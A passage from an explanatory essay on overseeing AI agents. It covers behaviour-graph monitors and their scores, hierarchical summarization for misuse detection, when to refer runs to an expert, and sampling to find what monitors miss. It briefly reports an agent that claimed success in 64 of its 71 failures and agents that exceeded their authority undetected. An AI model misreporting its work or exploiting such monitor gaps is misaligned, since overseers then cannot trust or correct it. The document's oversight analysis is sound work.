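Sun and colleagues also built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which reorganises a session's record before the monitor reads it. Ordinary code first cuts the record into pieces of evidence, such as a tool call with its result, and keeps each piece's identifier. It then groups the pieces into behaviours, each made up of a user's demand, the agent's actions and its response. Finally, it groups behaviours from the same task and links related groups. No model is used until the monitor reads the result and makes its judgement.

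On the real sessions, the eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 without the graph and between 0.28 and 0.52 with it. A monitor got 1 point for describing the same decision as the reference answer, along with its effect and the choice left to the user. It got 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a different decision. The final score averages these points over all the sessions and two judging models, so it is not a detection rate. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the answers matched fully and the rest did not match, or that every answer matched partially.

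The graph raised the scores of seven of the eight models, in one case from 0.38 to 0.48. The task was artificially easy in one respect, because the monitor was told that every session contained a decision worth checking. But Sun and colleagues ran the models with reasoning turned off or set low, so they could probably do better.

Organising the evidence can't fix the main problem. When Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models with the graph, the monitor had the necessary evidence every time but picked something else or misunderstood what it read. The invoice run might gain little from the graph for the same reason, since twelve entries are easy to organise but someone still has to notice that 39 and 66 differ.

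A separate test included 50 sessions with nothing to report. Without the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions that needed attention and 88% of those that didn't, so its flags barely distinguished between them. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively. If one session in ten needed attention, about 27% of GLM-5.3's flags would be correct, and it would miss nearly half of the sessions that needed attention. Overseers could use its flags to decide which sessions to read first, but the flags are too unreliable to justify skipping the rest.

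### Summaries of many runs

Some problems are visible only across many runs. An agent that clicks a button on a website may be testing the site, but thousands of such clicks may be advertising fraud. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns.

A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, from which a model writes a report on the overall pattern, usually across one user's interactions. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions, so a reviewer can check the originals. The model is also told to flag obvious harm that isn't on its list of harms, and it once flagged attempts to buy components for explosives.

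Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals and rated 96% as at least mostly accurate and 98% as at least mostly complete. These are good results for an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But staff were judging whether the summaries were good enough to detect misuse by customers, and a summary can be complete for that purpose and still omit a mistaken deletion.

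An always-visible list would also help here, because each stage of summarising could drop an entry. The software could include every deletion and outside message unchanged in the final report, or at least give an exact count of them.

### When to call in an expert

Sometimes the right entry is on the screen but the overseer can't judge it. The product can then refer the run to someone with more expertise, but it isn't clear when a referral is worthwhile.

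Let p be the chance that the run contains a risky action, L the loss that catching it would avert, and c the cost of the expert's review. The ordinary overseer catches a risky action with probability q₁ and the expert with probability q₂. The expected cost is then

> without referral: p × (1 − q₁) × L
>
> with referral: p × (1 − q₂) × L + c

Referral is cheaper when the second line is smaller than the first. With d = q₂ − q₁, the expert's gain in detection, this simplifies to

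> p × d × L > c

If d is 0.4, L is $10,000 and c is $20, the product should refer any run with p above 20 ÷ (0.4 × 10,000), or 0.5%. A gain of 0.4 is roughly the difference between the beginners and the advanced programmers in the Python study, although those groups were very small.

The monitor from the earlier worked example shows how this threshold would work. A flag raised the risk from 1% to 23%, and the absence of a flag lowered it to 0.41%. The product should therefore refer only the 26 flagged runs. Reviewing them would cost $520 and avert an expected loss of $24,000, while reviewing the other 974 would cost $19,480 and avert an expected loss of only $16,000. Without the monitor, every run would have a 1% risk and the product should refer them all. It should also refer them all if the agent did something risky in 10% of runs, because even an unflagged run would then have a 4.3% risk.

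When L is smaller, p must be higher for a review to be worthwhile. If L is $300, which may be closer to the stakes for a household, a $20 review is worthwhile only when p is above about 17%. A stronger model that charges five cents would be worth consulting when p is above about 0.04%, if its d were the same.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of referral on 361 computer tasks. Its alarm detects signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and phrases like "going in circles". It sensibly does not rely on the agent's final report, since the agent claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures. Using the alarm to choose which tasks to hand to a stronger model raised the number of fully solved tasks from 290 to 305. Perfect choices would have raised it to 313, so the alarm achieved about two thirds of the possible gain. However, the test covered failures to finish a task,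 not risky actions.

The value of d depends on who the second reviewer is. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. An ordinary reviewer placed after the check would therefore have caught about 5% of the dangerous commands it missed. With d at 0.05, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.5% to 4%. For the accountant's address, an outside expert's d may be zero or negative, because only the owner knows whether the address is still right.

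Designers sometimes set a target referral rate instead. Yocco calls it healthy when an agent asks for help in 5% to 15% of tasks. Under the rule above, the right rate could be close to 0% for sorting photos and 100% for large payments.

### Finding out what a monitor misses

An overseer soon notices false alarms, but she isn't alerted to a risky run that the monitor let through. Kumar and colleagues' alarm has a mathematical guarantee on its false-alarm rate but not on its misses. At a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, it caught 42% of the failures. Yan also cites a test with deliberately ambiguous user requests, in which automatic permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority.

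The direct way to find misses is to have somebody read a random sample of unflagged runs. If q is the true share of risky runs among them, the chance that a sample of n contains none is

> (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of unflagged runs were risky, a reviewer who read 300 of them would have about a 5% chance of seeing no risky ones. If she finds none, she can therefore be fairly confident that the share is below 1%, provided she can recognise a risky action. Showing that the share is below 0.41% would take about 730 runs. A company can do this across all its customers, but a shop owner can't do it alone.

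Sumers and colleagues describe a sample that is less useful for this purpose. When a customer's summary suggested misuse, reviewers read the interactions it cited and a random selection. This can reveal a misleading citation, but the sample excludes customers whose summaries did not suggest misuse.

Testing with planted cases requires fewer readings. A company can insert harmless imitations of risky actions and count how many the monitor and the overseer catch, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous prompts. The result applies only to the kinds of risky actions the company thought to imitate.

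### The invoice run again

Suppose the software holds deletions, permission changes and outside messages until the owner answers, and lets the agent do everything else. Her summary could then read:

> **Done:** Sorted 148 invoices by year, renamed them and listed them in a spreadsheet.
>
> **Waiting for your decision:**
>
> 1. Permanently delete the folder "old" with its 66 files? The agent could not read 27 of them. It matched the other 39 as possible duplicates by supplier and amount only. *Keep / Move to trash / Delete / Ask my bookkeeper*
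> 2. Let anyone with the link open your Invoices folder? At present only you can open it. It contains 215 files. *Keep private / Allow*
> 3. Email that link to accounts@ledgerhouse.example? The address comes from messages that ended in March 2023. *Don't send / Send*

The always-visible list puts the three risky actions on the screen, and the software takes the numbers and the address from the log. The monitor has to put the deletion first and select the 27 unread scans as the important fact. This selection is the least reliable part, since a monitor given the same log could flag the spreadsheet to her instead. Ordinary code could find the scans more reliably by comparing the files the agent failed to read with those it is about to delete.

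The owner can answer the third question herself, but she might ask her bookkeeper about the first. If there is a 10% chance she would wrongly delete a document worth $1,000 to her, and the bookkeeper's d is 0.4, the review is worth $40 and costs $20. But moving the folder to the trash costs nothing and reduces L to almost zero while the trash keeps the files. She would then have no reason to pay for the review until the trash is about to be emptied.
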